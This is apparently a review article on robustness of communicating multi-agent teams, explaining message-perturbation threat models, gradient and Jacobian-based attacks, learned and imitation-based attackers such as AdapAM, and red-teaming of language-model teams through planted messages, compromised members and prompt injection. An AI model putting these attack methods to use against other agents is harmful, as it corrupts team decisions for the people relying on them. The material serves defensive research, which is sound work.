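# Learned attackers and fixed perturbations in making communicating multi-agent systems robust

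## How a team of agents can be attacked through its messages

In a communicating multi-agent system, agents such as robots or computer programs exchange messages and act on what they receive. In some of these teams, small neural networks steer drones, cars or game units and send each other short lists of numbers (vectors). In others, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write to each other in ordinary sentences while they debate a question or build software together. In both kinds of team, each agent relies on information that it cannot fully check, so an attacker who can plant a false message may spoil the whole team's work without tampering with most of the agents.

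A team is robust to such attacks if it still does its task when some messages are false. A common way to make a team robust is to include false messages in its training. Researchers draw these messages at random, reuse stored ones, copy recorded behaviour, or train an attacker by trial and error while the team is still learning.

### Three robots and one false number

Suppose three robots stand in separate corridors, 3, 5 and 8 steps from a shared goal. Each robot sees only its own position, and the team earns a reward only if all three reach the goal on the same step. The nearest robot can't work out how long to wait unless the others send it their distances. So each robot broadcasts its distance, all three take the largest number, 8, as the arrival time, and the nearest robot waits five steps before it sets off.

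If an attacker changes the 8 to a 6 on its way to the nearest robot, that robot waits three steps instead of five and arrives alone, two steps early. The team earns nothing, even though the robot's sensors and motors work and the other two robots follow the plan exactly.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, tested a team on a task of this kind called Hallway, with three corridors of length 4, 5 and 9. The team, trained without attacks, succeeded in every run when its messages were clean. Random noise on the messages cut its success rate to 53 per cent, and attackers that had learned which disturbances do the most damage cut it to zero.

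### Policies, rewards and returns

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, which in most of this work is a neural network. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the network so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run of the task, with later rewards usually counting a little less.

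Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, give a standard statement of the cooperative case. At time $t$, agent $i$ has a history $\tau_i$ of its own observations and actions, and it receives the messages $m_{-i}$ from its teammates. Its policy $\pi(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_{-i})$ gives the probability of each action $a_i$. The environment then pays a single reward $r_t$ to the whole team, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return

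$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Because the reward belongs to the team, one misled robot costs all of them the same.

In some tasks the designers decide what the messages mean, so that a message might give map coordinates, for example. In others the agents learn their own code for messages, and each agent then has a second policy that chooses what to send. The same framework applies to teams of language models, where the observation is the conversation so far, an action is a complete written response, and the reward comes from a judge or an answer key.

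### The attack budget

An attack on a vector message adds a perturbation $p$ to it:

$$m' = m + p, \qquad \lVert p \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The agent receives $m'$ in place of the true message $m$. The bars stand for the size of the perturbation, such as its Euclidean length, and $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget.

Yuan and colleagues write that robustness to perturbations without bounds is "almost impossible", which is why the attacker is given a budget. In the robot example, an attacker who could turn any message into any other could make a 6 arrive whatever the true distance was. The number would then carry no information, and the nearest robot could do no better than ignore it and guess. No defence could outperform a team that does not communicate, so a test of robustness would not separate good defences from bad ones. Under a budget of 2, a received 6 means that the true distance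 is between 4 and 8, which is less precise than an unaltered message but still useful to a policy.

Besides the size of a change, a threat model can limit how often the attacker reaches a message or how many messages it corrupts. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) let the attacker change a message beyond recognition, but it can reach each message only with some probability. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) limit the number of corrupted messages. Each agent in a team of $N$ receives $N-1$ messages, and the attacker may rewrite any $C$ of them as long as $C < (N-1)/2$, so that most messages stay uncorrupted. For three robots this allows no corrupted messages, since each robot receives only two and corrupting one would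 leave a tie. A team needs at least four members before the limit allows one. A majority also helps only where the uncorrupted messages contain overlapping information. In the corridors, only the farthest robot can see its own distance, so the other robots can't outvote a false report of it unless the robots pass on what they hear.

*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) measures how easily someone could notice an attack by how much the attacker changes each message, how many messages it changes at a time, and how often it attacks. A claim that a team is robust means little unless the reader knows which of these the attacker had to keep small.

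### When the messages are sentences

No simple distance works the same way for text. Sun, Zheng and colleagues point out that swapping one word in a sentence can produce a large numerical distance even though the sentence still looks normal. A small edit can also have a large effect, as when adding "not" reverses an instruction. Researchers studying language-model teams therefore mostly limit where the attacker can speak and to whom, but let it write any plausible sentence.

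In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025), He, Lin and colleagues gave an attacking language model access only to the incoming messages of a single victim agent. The attacker could affect the other agents only through what the victim then wrote to them. The attack achieved its goal in more than 40 per cent of test cases for every combination of software framework, task and communication structure that they tried.

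A dishonest member can also do damage, though the amount varies. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed three honest language-model agents on a line numbered 0 to 20 and gave them ten rounds of talk to gather at one point. The agents succeeded in 95 per cent of episodes when the fourth member was honest, 86 per cent when it was instructed to prevent agreement, and 83 per cent when it was trained by reinforcement learning to do so. Each figure rests on 500 episodes, so chance alone could account for the difference between the instructed and trained members. The trained member was also a limited opponent, because it chose only a position on the line and a template supplied the sentence around it.

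Language-model teams often fail even when nobody attacks them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of four to sixteen agents, running on two fairly small open models, to settle on one number. With no dishonest members, only 41.6 per cent of runs ended in a valid agreement. With dishonest members added, the groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a wrong value. An attacker can therefore stall such a team easily, and the fair comparison for a team under attack is its own performance without an attacker.

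### Where the attacker sits and what it knows

A threat model specifies what an attacker can reach and what it knows. Three threat models recur, and *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests language-model teams against all three.

In an **altered channel** attack, the sender is honest, but the attacker changes the message before it reaches the receiver, for example over a radio link between drones. The sender still has the original, so the two agents could in principle compare their copies. Standen and colleagues distinguish this from attacks that inject entirely new messages.

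**Compromised member.** One agent sends false messages under its own name. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), the compromised agent acts as before and changes only its messages, which makes it hard to spot. Its teammates do not know which member is compromised. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) starts from the same problem with text messages, where an agent cannot tell from its own position which ones to trust. (In computer science, a "Byzantine" component is one that may misbehave in any way.) An agent's own experience sometimes helps it judge a message. Yu and colleagues give the example of a searcher that is told the target is at a spot it has already searched and found empty.

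An attacker can change the user's instruction before the team starts work. Every agent may then begin from the same false premise, and cross-checking among honest agents will not reveal it.

These three are not the only possibilities. *TAMAS* (2025), a collection of tests for language-model teams, also includes attackers who slip malicious tools into an agent's toolkit.

A white-box attacker knows the team's networks in full, including their weights. A black-box attacker does not, but black-box attackers vary widely in what else they know or can access. Xue and colleagues call their setting black-box, yet their attacker learns from the team's rewards over many practice runs, which an outsider could seldom arrange. The attacker of He and colleagues knows the task but neither the models nor who talks to whom. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative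 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most attacks in the literature assume too much access. They study attackers who can read the agents' observations but know nothing else, and attackers with no access. Their attacks disturb what agents observe rather than what agents send.

### Where training attacks come from

The easiest attacks need no knowledge of the team. A designer picks a noise distribution and draws from it, as Yu and colleagues do when they add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every number in a message or replace the message with random values. For text, the equivalent is a stored list of attacks. These attacks are fixed perturbations, meaning they stay the same however the defender changes. The defender is whatever is being trained, either the team itself or a message filter attached to it.

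A white-box attacker can use the gradient $g$ of the agent's network, which shows how a small change in each number of the message would move the agent's choice. The attacker adds $p = \varepsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert$ to the message, which is one step of the permitted size $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction, or takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This requires no training, but Standen and colleagues explain that changing an agent's action may not hurt the team, because a second action is often about as good as the first. One of their remedies is to push the agent towards the action that the agent itself estimates to be worst.

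Gradient attacks can be adaptive or fixed, depending on whether the designer recomputes them after each update of the defender or computes them once and stores them. Yu and colleagues computed theirs once, after they had finished training the team. They built a dataset in which a third of the messages were random and another third came from gradient attacks, and used it to train a component that rates how reliable each incoming message is.

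A third route is to imitate either attackers or defenders. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned their attacking models on about 4,000 worked examples of attack writing before reinforcement learning, since an untrained attacker would have wasted the early rounds on useless attempts. Sun, Liu and colleagues imitated the defenders by training a small network on 1,000 recorded conversations to predict how the other members would move. Their attacker practised on that network because running a full team of language models for every attempt takes too much computation.

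Finally, the learned attacker has its own policy, which reinforcement learning trains using the negative of the team's reward. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes such attackers from greedy ones, which do as much harm as they can at each step. A learned attacker can wait, for example by leaving the robots' early messages alone and sending the false number only when the nearest robot no longer has time to correct its mistake. According to Standen and colleagues, a learned attacker takes much more computation and fits only the system it trained on.

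### The max-min objective

Write $J(\pi, \xi)$ for the expected return of a team with policy $\pi$ against an attacker with policy $\xi$, and $\Xi_\varepsilon$ for all attackers that stay within the budget. The robust team is then the solution of

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi \in \Xi_\varepsilon}\ J(\pi, \xi).$$

A worst-case objective scores each team policy against the attacker that hurts it most and selects the policy with the highest score. Xue and colleagues use an objective of this form to train a message filter, with the team's return as the score.

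Training on a fixed distribution $D$ of perturbations solves a different problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p \sim D}\left[J(\pi, p)\right].$$

Suppose policy A earns 10 on 99 of every 100 noise draws and 0 on the other, while policy B earns 8 on all of them. Training on the noise selects A, which averages 9.9. The max-min objective selects B, because an attacker who finds A's one bad draw will use it every time. But B earns two points less than A on the other 99 draws, so whether it is the better choice depends on how likely it is that someone will search for the bad one.

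In practice, nobody computes the inner minimum exactly. Training produces a strong attacker, but a stronger one may exist within the same budget, so the return a team earns against the attacker it trained with is only an upper limit on its worst-case return. Some methods deliberately optimize something other than the minimum. Yuan and colleagues, for example, train their team on its average return against a population of different attackers.

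With language models, the attackers' and defenders' objectives may not be exact opposites. Pan and colleagues write their objective in max-min form, but they reward the attackers when the team's final output is unsafe, and the defenders both for safe output and for correct answers. An attacker earns nothing for leading the team to a wrong sum, so training doesn't encourage it to learn that kind of attack.

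## The case for fixed perturbations

Many message failures involve no attacker. Radio links fade underwater and underground, moving robots block each other's signals, and remote services time out. These faults don't adapt when the team gets better at coping with them. If a designer can estimate how often each fault occurs, the distribution $D$ is known, and training for the best average return under $D$ is the right problem to solve. A team trained for the worst case would give up some of that return to guard against an attacker it won't face.

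Language-model teams have the same kind of trouble. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected lost, late, stale, incomplete and corrupted messages into teams working on 100 web, office and programming tasks. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2 per cent ended in a failed task. A run could count as failed because evidence was not delivered, even if its answer was right, so the rate of wrong answers might be lower. Incomplete messages were the hardest to notice. In 76.2 per cent of the fully recorded failures that involved them, nothing signalled a problem at the time, since a message can lose half its evidence and still be well-formed.

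### From random noise to stored prompts

The simplest fixed perturbation is random noise. *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (2026), which concerns teams of different types of robot, adds it during training just before the receiver decodes the message. One version applies Gaussian noise of the same strength to every link, while another lets the noise depend on the types involved. Random noise can interfere with training, because agents often learn their message code from gradients that flow from the receiver's network back into the sender's, and a channel that alters bits at random blocks those gradients. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes a solution by Freed and colleagues, who used a randomized encoding to make such a channel mathematically equivalent to one with additive noise,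 which gradients can pass through.

Designers can also delete messages. Kim and colleagues' Message-Dropout method randomly drops messages from teammates during training, so agents can't learn to depend on receiving all of them. Masking hides only part of a message. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) used masking in a communication game for two agents, which learned to send redundant information. Their communication protocol worked over a broad range of noise levels, including no noise. Agents trained on complete messages did far worse when parts were missing.

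Redundancy protects better against random message loss than against an attacker who chooses which messages to delete. Suppose the farthest robot in the corridor example sends its distance three times over a channel that loses each message independently with probability one half. All three copies are lost one time in eight, but an attacker who can delete any three messages can delete all three copies every time. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) addresses a related weakness, the tendency of learned communication to concentrate on a few channels. Its method trains an adversary to find and mask the critical channels, so the perturbation is learned rather than fixed.

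A rule-based liar follows a fixed rule, such as always reporting 6 or resending an old message. For a language model, the rule is an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that defines an agent's role. *TAMAS* includes agents instructed to produce wrong or nonsensical output, agents instructed to collude, and agents with similar jobs instructed to contradict each other. The model may phrase its lies differently in each run, but the rule stays the same no matter how the other agents respond.

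The last form is a pool of stored adversarial prompts. *TAMAS* contains 100 harmless tasks and 300 attack cases, with ten cases for each of six attack types in each of five subject areas. It is a test collection, but a designer could build a training pool the same way. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) credits such collections with making attack distributions "inspectable and reusable". A designer can read the whole pool, count the attacks of each type and add whatever is missing.

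### Training on recordings

Fixed perturbations take little compute because they can be added to recordings of a team that has already finished training. In *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built Herald, a small network that sits between each agent and its incoming messages and leaves the team's own weights unchanged. Herald replaces lost messages with predictions, and a verifier rejects messages that look manipulated.

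To train the predictor, Hu and colleagues recorded 240 episodes of StarCraft combat, a standard test in which each agent controls one unit, and deleted messages from the recordings. The original messages served as the correct answers, so they could use ordinary supervised learning. Herald's predictions change how the team plays, so after 3,000 updates they recorded another 240 episodes with Herald running and trained for 800 more updates on a mixture of old and new episodes.

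With 90 per cent of messages lost, Herald kept on average 92.1 per cent of the team's win rate with perfect communication. In a scenario called corridor, the team won 57.9 per cent of games with perfect communication, 52.5 per cent with Herald, and 13.5 per cent when it left out the lost messages. Herald also worked at loss rates it had not trained on, from 60 to 97.5 per cent, and when losses came in bursts.

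Keeping the team frozen also avoids a common failure of multi-agent training, in which a working policy collapses while several networks adjust to one another. Hu and colleagues trained the agents together with two rival prediction modules for 10,000 steps, and win rates fell to 1 per cent or less. This was one short trial of other people's methods, so it is weak evidence against joint training in general.

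Prepared attacks also make tests repeatable. Every method in the Herald study played the same 1,000 episodes, with the same random seeds for lost and manipulated messages. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool for language-model teams that records delayed and normal messages under the same type of log entry, so developers can compare a run with the delay to one without it. Zhou and colleagues matched runs by task, model, fault and repetition to isolate the effect of who talks to whom. Teams with a second route for evidence to reach the deciding agent succeeded in 53.0 per cent of faulty runs, against about 3 per cent for the two layouts without one. An attacker that kept learning would have treated each layout differently, making the results harder to compare.

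Knowing the exact rule behind an attack also helps explain odd results. The Flip manipulation in the Herald study changes between 10 and 30 of the 33 fields in a message to other legal values. With 10 changed fields and no verifier, the team sometimes won more often than with no attack. The forged messages always arrived, while nine in ten real ones were lost, and each forgery still had 23 correct fields.

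### Gradient attacks on a two-number message

Gradient attacks are a borderline case because the procedure is fixed but its output depends on the network under attack. The one-step attack replaces $m$ with $m' = m + \varepsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert$, where $g$ is the gradient of a loss $L(m)​$ that grows as the agent becomes less likely to choose its original action. If the budget limits each number in $m$ separately, the attacker instead moves every number by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

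Suppose a car at a junction must wait or go, and a car it can't see sends it the message $m = (1, -1)$. Its network prefers waiting by the margin

$$d(m) = 0.6\,m_1 - 0.8\,m_2 - 0.9.$$

For the true message, $d = 0.6 + 0.8 - 0.9 = 0.5$, so the car waits. To get a smooth loss, turn the margin into a probability of waiting, $1/(1+e^{-d}) \approx 0.62$, and let $L$ be minus its logarithm. The gradient is then

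$$g = -(1-0.62)\,(0.6,\,-0.8) \approx (-0.23,\ 0.30),$$

which has length 0.38. Dividing by that length gives the direction $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$, the altered message is $(0.4, -0.2)$. The margin becomes $0.24 + 0.16 - 0.9 = -0.5$, and the car drives into the junction.

A random push of the same length changes the decision only if it points within 60 degrees of the worst direction, which happens one time in three. If the message had 100 numbers, with the same margin and gradient length, fewer than one random direction in a million would change the decision. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attacker who knows the network.

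Early work on message attacks found this in practice. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied simulated drones and self-driving vehicles that share the inner activations of their vision networks to detect objects together. Uniform random noise had no effect on detection, but gradient attacks within the same budget lowered a detection score out of 100 from 89.93 to 52.31 when one of four vehicles was malicious. Tu and colleagues then trained the network on attacks, computing a new one for every training example. This raised the score under attack to 90.00 without reducing performance when there was no attack.

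*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for attacks on what agents see. Adversarial training raised a four-agent team's success rate in the worst of 21 attack settings from 2.5 to 59.2 per cent, while its success rate without attacks stayed at about 96 per cent.

Tu and colleagues recomputed their attacks as the network changed, so their training was close to co-training, although their attacker did not learn. A network's margin is seldom linear, so an attack that takes a single step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead and pulls the message back whenever it exceeds the budget.

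### Finding the weakest link

In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues asked where a gradient attacker should spend a limited budget. Their white-box attacker alters messages to only one victim at a time. For each agent $i$, it computes how the loss changes with every number in every incoming message. The array of these derivatives is called the Jacobian. The message from agent $j$ receives the score

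$$P(i,j) = \sum_{n} \left| \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial m_{j,n}} \right|,$$

where $n$ runs over the numbers in the message. In the junction example the score is $0.23 + 0.30 = 0.53$. If a message from another car had derivatives of 0.05 and 0.02, its score would be 0.07, and the attacker would leave it alone.

The attacker uses the same scores for all three choices: it selects each agent's highest-scoring messages, picks as its victim the agent whose selected messages have the largest total, and attacks only when that total exceeds a threshold. It can use the ordinary loss or one of two new ones based on Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the return from each action. The maximum loss pushes the victim towards the action with the lowest Q-value. The weighted loss pushes it towards all the inferior actions, in proportion to how much worse the victim estimates each one to be, which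 may do less damage but has a better chance of changing the victim's action.

Standen and colleagues attacked two communication methods. In full observation sharing, agents send everything they see. In Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), agents choose among four two-number messages whose meanings they have learned. The five environments were a navigation game for three agents, two games in which three predators hunt six prey, and two traffic junctions with up to 5 and up to 20 cars. Each method was tested in each environment with attacks on roughly a quarter, half or three quarters of the time steps, which gave thirty scenarios. The baselines used six older rules for timing an attack, chose their messages at random and used the ordinary loss.

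The Jacobian attacks did the most damage in half of the 30 scenarios, where they improved on the baselines by a mean of 42 per cent. Choosing messages by score worked about as well as choosing them at random, or better, in 29 of the 30. At the large junction with full observation sharing, the team's average reward was −28.2 without attacks. The weighted-loss attack, used on a quarter of the steps, cut it to −169.8 and raised the average number of collisions from 0.14 to 13.55. But with attacks on three quarters of the steps, an older timing rule did more harm than either Jacobian attack. Another older rule changed the victim's action every time it attacked but left the reward at about −29, so a high rate of changed actions is a poor measure of damage.

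RIAL was much harder to disrupt. In the large junction, its worst result under attack was −32.8, against −25.8 without attacks. Standen and colleagues suggest that a receiver could replace any altered message with the nearest valid one. In their RIAL set-up, neighbouring messages such as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are 2 apart and the budget is 1, so an attack can move a message at most halfway to another valid one. This correction would undo practically every attack in their RIAL tests, but they tested only undefended teams.

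Some attacks improved the team's performance. In the navigation game with full observation sharing, the team earned 1.56 without attacks and 1.98 under the maximum-loss attack on a quarter of the steps. Seven of the eight attacks at that rate raised the reward. With RIAL, the reward rose from 0.68 to as much as 1.38. Standen and colleagues attribute this to local optima: the team had settled on a policy that small adjustments could not improve, although better policies existed. A forced change of action sometimes put the team on a better path. They had assumed that the agents' Q-values were accurate, but concede that the evidence does not support this assumption well.

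Errors in a trained value function misdirect any attack that relies on it. If the junction in the example is actually empty, the car was wrong to wait and the attack corrects its mistake. A team with poor Q-value estimates may therefore look robust because the attack keeps choosing harmless actions, and training on such attacks may waste effort on perturbations that do no damage. A designer can guard against both problems by replaying each attack and measuring the team's return. A learned attacker avoids this particular error because it trains on the reward itself.

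### What the set leaves out

The main objection to prepared attacks is that training covers only the patterns in the set. That coverage can be narrow. In the Herald study, Hu and colleagues trained one verifier for Flip, one for replayed messages and one for gradient attacks, and tested each only against its own kind of manipulation. Each held up at higher attack rates than it had trained on, but the results don't show how the replay verifier would handle a Flip message.

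Even training against recomputed attacks leaves gaps when the threat model is too small. Tu and colleagues found that a network trained against one malicious vehicle scored 75.28 when three of the four vehicles were malicious. Training against three raised this to 88.51 and lowered clean performance by about half a point. *TodyComm* (2026), a method that adjusts who talks to whom in a language-model team, mostly kept its accuracy when the attack type changed between training and testing. Its accuracy dropped more when attacks became much more frequent, for example when the attack rate rose from 0.4 in training to 0.7 in testing.

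An adaptive attacker, which searches for gaps in a defence, is harder to prepare for than a fixed attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven defences for single agents that may encounter hidden instructions in the data they retrieve. On one model, the most effective fixed attack on each defence succeeded in 21.7 per cent of cases on average, and the most effective adaptive attack in 41.8 per cent. Part of that difference may come from the choice of cases, since the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases picked for their vulnerability and the fixed ones on 420.

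The usual reply is to broaden the set, but adding attacks does not always do that. When He, Wang and colleagues added examples from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. The attacker had found two templates that worked and kept producing variations on them. For their own method, RETA, they also rewarded the attacker for strategies that earlier attacks did not explain, stored every successful attack, and trained the defender on the stored set. Each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, with averages of 2.92 and 3.75 per cent on the two models tested.

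This is good evidence that a frozen attack set can prepare a defender for adaptive attacks, at least for single agents. However, the variety of the attacks doesn't explain the whole result, because RETA also trains the defender to reason about whether each action follows from the user's task. In a separate comparison, adding such reasoning cut the success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6 to 4.19 per cent. A learned attacker produced the frozen set, so the two approaches were complementary in this case.

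A set of prepared attacks can also grow over time. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), which does not study multi-agent teams, extends adversarial training so that a model can adapt to new attacks. The defender is then vulnerable to a new attack only until the next update. More frequent updates shorten that period, but they also add back the work that prepared attacks were meant to avoid. If the designer collects new attacks after every change to the defender, the process is co-training.

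## The case for attackers built by imitation

A real attacker watches what the team does and chooses its next message in response, which a stored attack cannot do. A designer with recordings of such attackers can train a network to choose messages as they did. This cloned attacker can react to situations that aren't in the recordings, but it stops changing once training ends.

Researchers also use imitation to copy the victim. An attacker who can't read a team's weights may still be able to record what the agents perceive and do, and then train a network, called a surrogate or proxy, to behave like them. The attacker can read the surrogate's weights, use them to work out an attack, and hope that the same attack fools the real team.

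Finally, a learned attacker can first be trained by imitation, as Pan and colleagues did in their supervised warm-up. Reinforcement learning then changes the copied behaviour, so a defence trained this way mainly provides evidence about learned attackers.

Most research on teams concerns stand-ins. None of the studies cited here clones recorded attacks on a communicating team and trains a defender against the clone, so the case for cloned attackers rests more on argument than on experiment.

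### Behaviour cloning and GAIL

Behaviour cloning treats copying as a prediction problem. It starts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of situations $s$ and the actions $a$ that the recorded agent took in them. For a cloned attacker, $a$ is the false message. For a stand-in, it is the victim's action. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy to make its average error as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell(\pi_\theta(s),\, a)\right].$$

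When the actions are discrete, the loss $\ell$ is usually $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. For example, if a recorded car waited at a junction, the loss is 0.11 when the network gave waiting a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when it gave waiting a probability of 0.1.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a second network, the discriminator $D_\phi$, which estimates the probability that a pair $(s,a)$ came from the recordings and not from the imitator. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, give the objective as

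$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\log D_\phi(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\log\left(1 - D_\phi(s,a)\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the recorded policy. Suppose that waiting at a certain junction makes up 3 per cent of the recorded pairs and only 1 per cent of the imitator's. The best possible discriminator gives this pair the value $3/(3+1) = 0.75$. Reinforcement learning then trains the imitator with $-\log(1-D_\phi)$ as its reward, which is 1.39 here. A pair that is equally common in both sources earns 0.69, and one that the imitator produces three times too often earns 0.29. The imitator therefore waits at that junction more often, until the discriminator can no longer tell the two sources apart.

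Behaviour cloning needs only the recordings. Standard GAIL also requires running the imitator in the environment or a simulator, because the second term averages over situations the imitator reaches. The benefit is that the imitator loses reward when it drifts into situations the recorded agent never visited.

### What imitation offers a designer

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs a reward, which somebody has to define. That is simple when the team plays a game with a score, but harder when the harm is a delay, a leak or a subtly bad decision. Behaviour cloning, which trains the attacker to imitate recorded attacks, needs no reward. It also keeps the attacks realistic, because the recorded attackers worked with the access and patience that real attackers have. Reinforcement learning may instead find a quirk of the simulator that no outsider would exploit, and the defender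 then trains against an attack that will never come. However, recordings contain only the attacks that somebody noticed.

Imitation also takes few interactions with the team. Andam and colleagues built stand-ins from 5,000 environment steps, while some of the teams they attacked had trained for about 5 million.

The other common argument is that a stand-in works when the team's internals are hidden. This matters a lot to an outsider but less to the team's own designer, who can usually read the weights and compute gradients. A stand-in can still help the designer if parts of the team belong to someone else, such as a language model behind a paid interface, or if running the real team takes too many resources, as it did for Sun, Liu and colleagues. It also gives the designer an estimate of what an outsider could achieve.

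### AdapAM

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) combines a stand-in with reinforcement learning. Its attack, AdapAM, perturbs the observations of one agent at a time and does not alter the messages. The agents' policy stays frozen throughout.

At each time step, one network reads the state of the environment and picks a victim. A second network reads the same state and the victim's identity, and picks the action the victim should take. Splitting the decision keeps the search small. With ten agents and 15 actions each, the networks choose among 10 victims and then among 15 actions, instead of among 150 combinations.

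AdapAM then has to make the victim take the chosen action $\tilde a$. It looks for an altered observation $\tilde o$, close to the true observation $o$, that minimizes

$$\lVert o - \tilde o \rVert + \max\left(\max_{a \neq \tilde a} Z(a) - Z(\tilde a),\ 0\right).$$

Here $Z(a)$ is the score that the network gives to action $a$ before converting scores to probabilities. The second term measures how far the highest score among the other actions exceeds the chosen action's score. If waiting scores 2.0 and the chosen action, going, scores 1.4, the term is 0.6, and it falls to zero once going scores as high as waiting. Minimizing this expression requires the network's gradients, which the attacker can't get from the real team. AdapAM gets them from a stand-in for each agent, trained with a multi-agent version of GAIL on the team's observations and actions.

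The two networks that choose the victim and the action learn by soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method that adds a bonus for varied choices so that the policy keeps exploring. Their reward is the negative of the team's. AdapAM therefore uses imitation to steer an agent and reinforcement learning to decide which agent to steer and toward which action. Chen and colleagues call the setting strictly black-box because the attacker has no access to the team's weights or training algorithm. But during its own training the attacker also uses the full state of the environment, the team's reward and many practice episodes in an environment that it controls. A designer has all of these, but an outsider would need a good simulator.

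The tests covered four StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation games. There were four baselines:

- MASafe, as Chen and colleagues describe it, adds random perturbations to every agent's observations.
- AMCA finds important agents by an evolutionary search and perturbs observations after learning harmful actions.
- AMI takes direct control of one fixed agent and learns how that agent should act.
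- The method of Lin and colleagues perturbs the observations of one fixed agent to induce harmful actions.

Chen and colleagues attacked an ordinary team and one hardened with ROMANCE, a method that trains a team against a varied set of learned attackers. The table gives the share of games each team won when attacked at every time step, with MASafe as the strongest baseline.

| Scenario | Ordinary team, no attack | Under AdapAM | Under MASafe | Hardened team, no attack | Under AdapAM | Under MASafe |
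|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 1c3s5z | 100% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| StarCraft 8m | 100% | 0% | 6% | 94% | 0% | 10% |
| StarCraft bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 90% | 24% | 21% |
| StarCraft 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 28% | 23% | 84% | 29% | 25% |
| Football counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 0% | 3% |
| Football 3 vs 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 10% |

The navigation games are scored by reward, not by wins. Under AdapAM, the ordinary team's reward fell from −9.7 to −38.8 in one game and from −547 to −1,059 in the other. Both rewards were slightly lower than under any baseline.

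Chen and colleagues write that AdapAM had the larger effect on the hardened team "in all cases", but their figures show that MASafe had the larger effect in the two largest StarCraft battles. MASafe, though, disturbed every agent and changed individual observation values by up to 0.31 to 0.40, depending on the environment. AdapAM did comparable or greater damage while disturbing only one agent at a time and changing values by 0.10 to 0.19.

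Hardening with ROMANCE barely helped against AdapAM. The hardened and unhardened teams both lost every game in four scenarios, so a difference could appear only in the two largest battles, where the hardened team won one or two percentage points more. In each of those battles, ROMANCE had lowered the team's clean performance by 10 points.

It is hard to tell how much of AdapAM's success comes from imitation. AMI needs no stand-in because it controls its agent's actions directly, yet the ordinary team won between 5 and 39 per cent of games against it. AMI's full control of a fixed agent did less damage than AdapAM's imperfect control of a well-chosen one, which suggests that the learned choice of victim matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the real victim took the intended action, or how much stronger the attack would have been with the team's true gradients. Either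 figure would show how good the stand-in was.

### An earlier attack on robot messages

In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (2023), Wu, Ye and colleagues attacked the robots' messages with an attacker trained without interacting with the environment. They assumed that the attacker had intercepted the robots' observations, messages and actions, and they used behaviour cloning to train a separate clone of each robot. They added slightly noisy copies of the recorded inputs to the training data to make the clones' gradients more useful.

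The attacker had no access to the team's rewards, so Wu and colleagues derived one from the clones. For a team of $N$ robots, the attacker earns

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \log \hat\pi_j(a_j \mid v_j, m_j),$$

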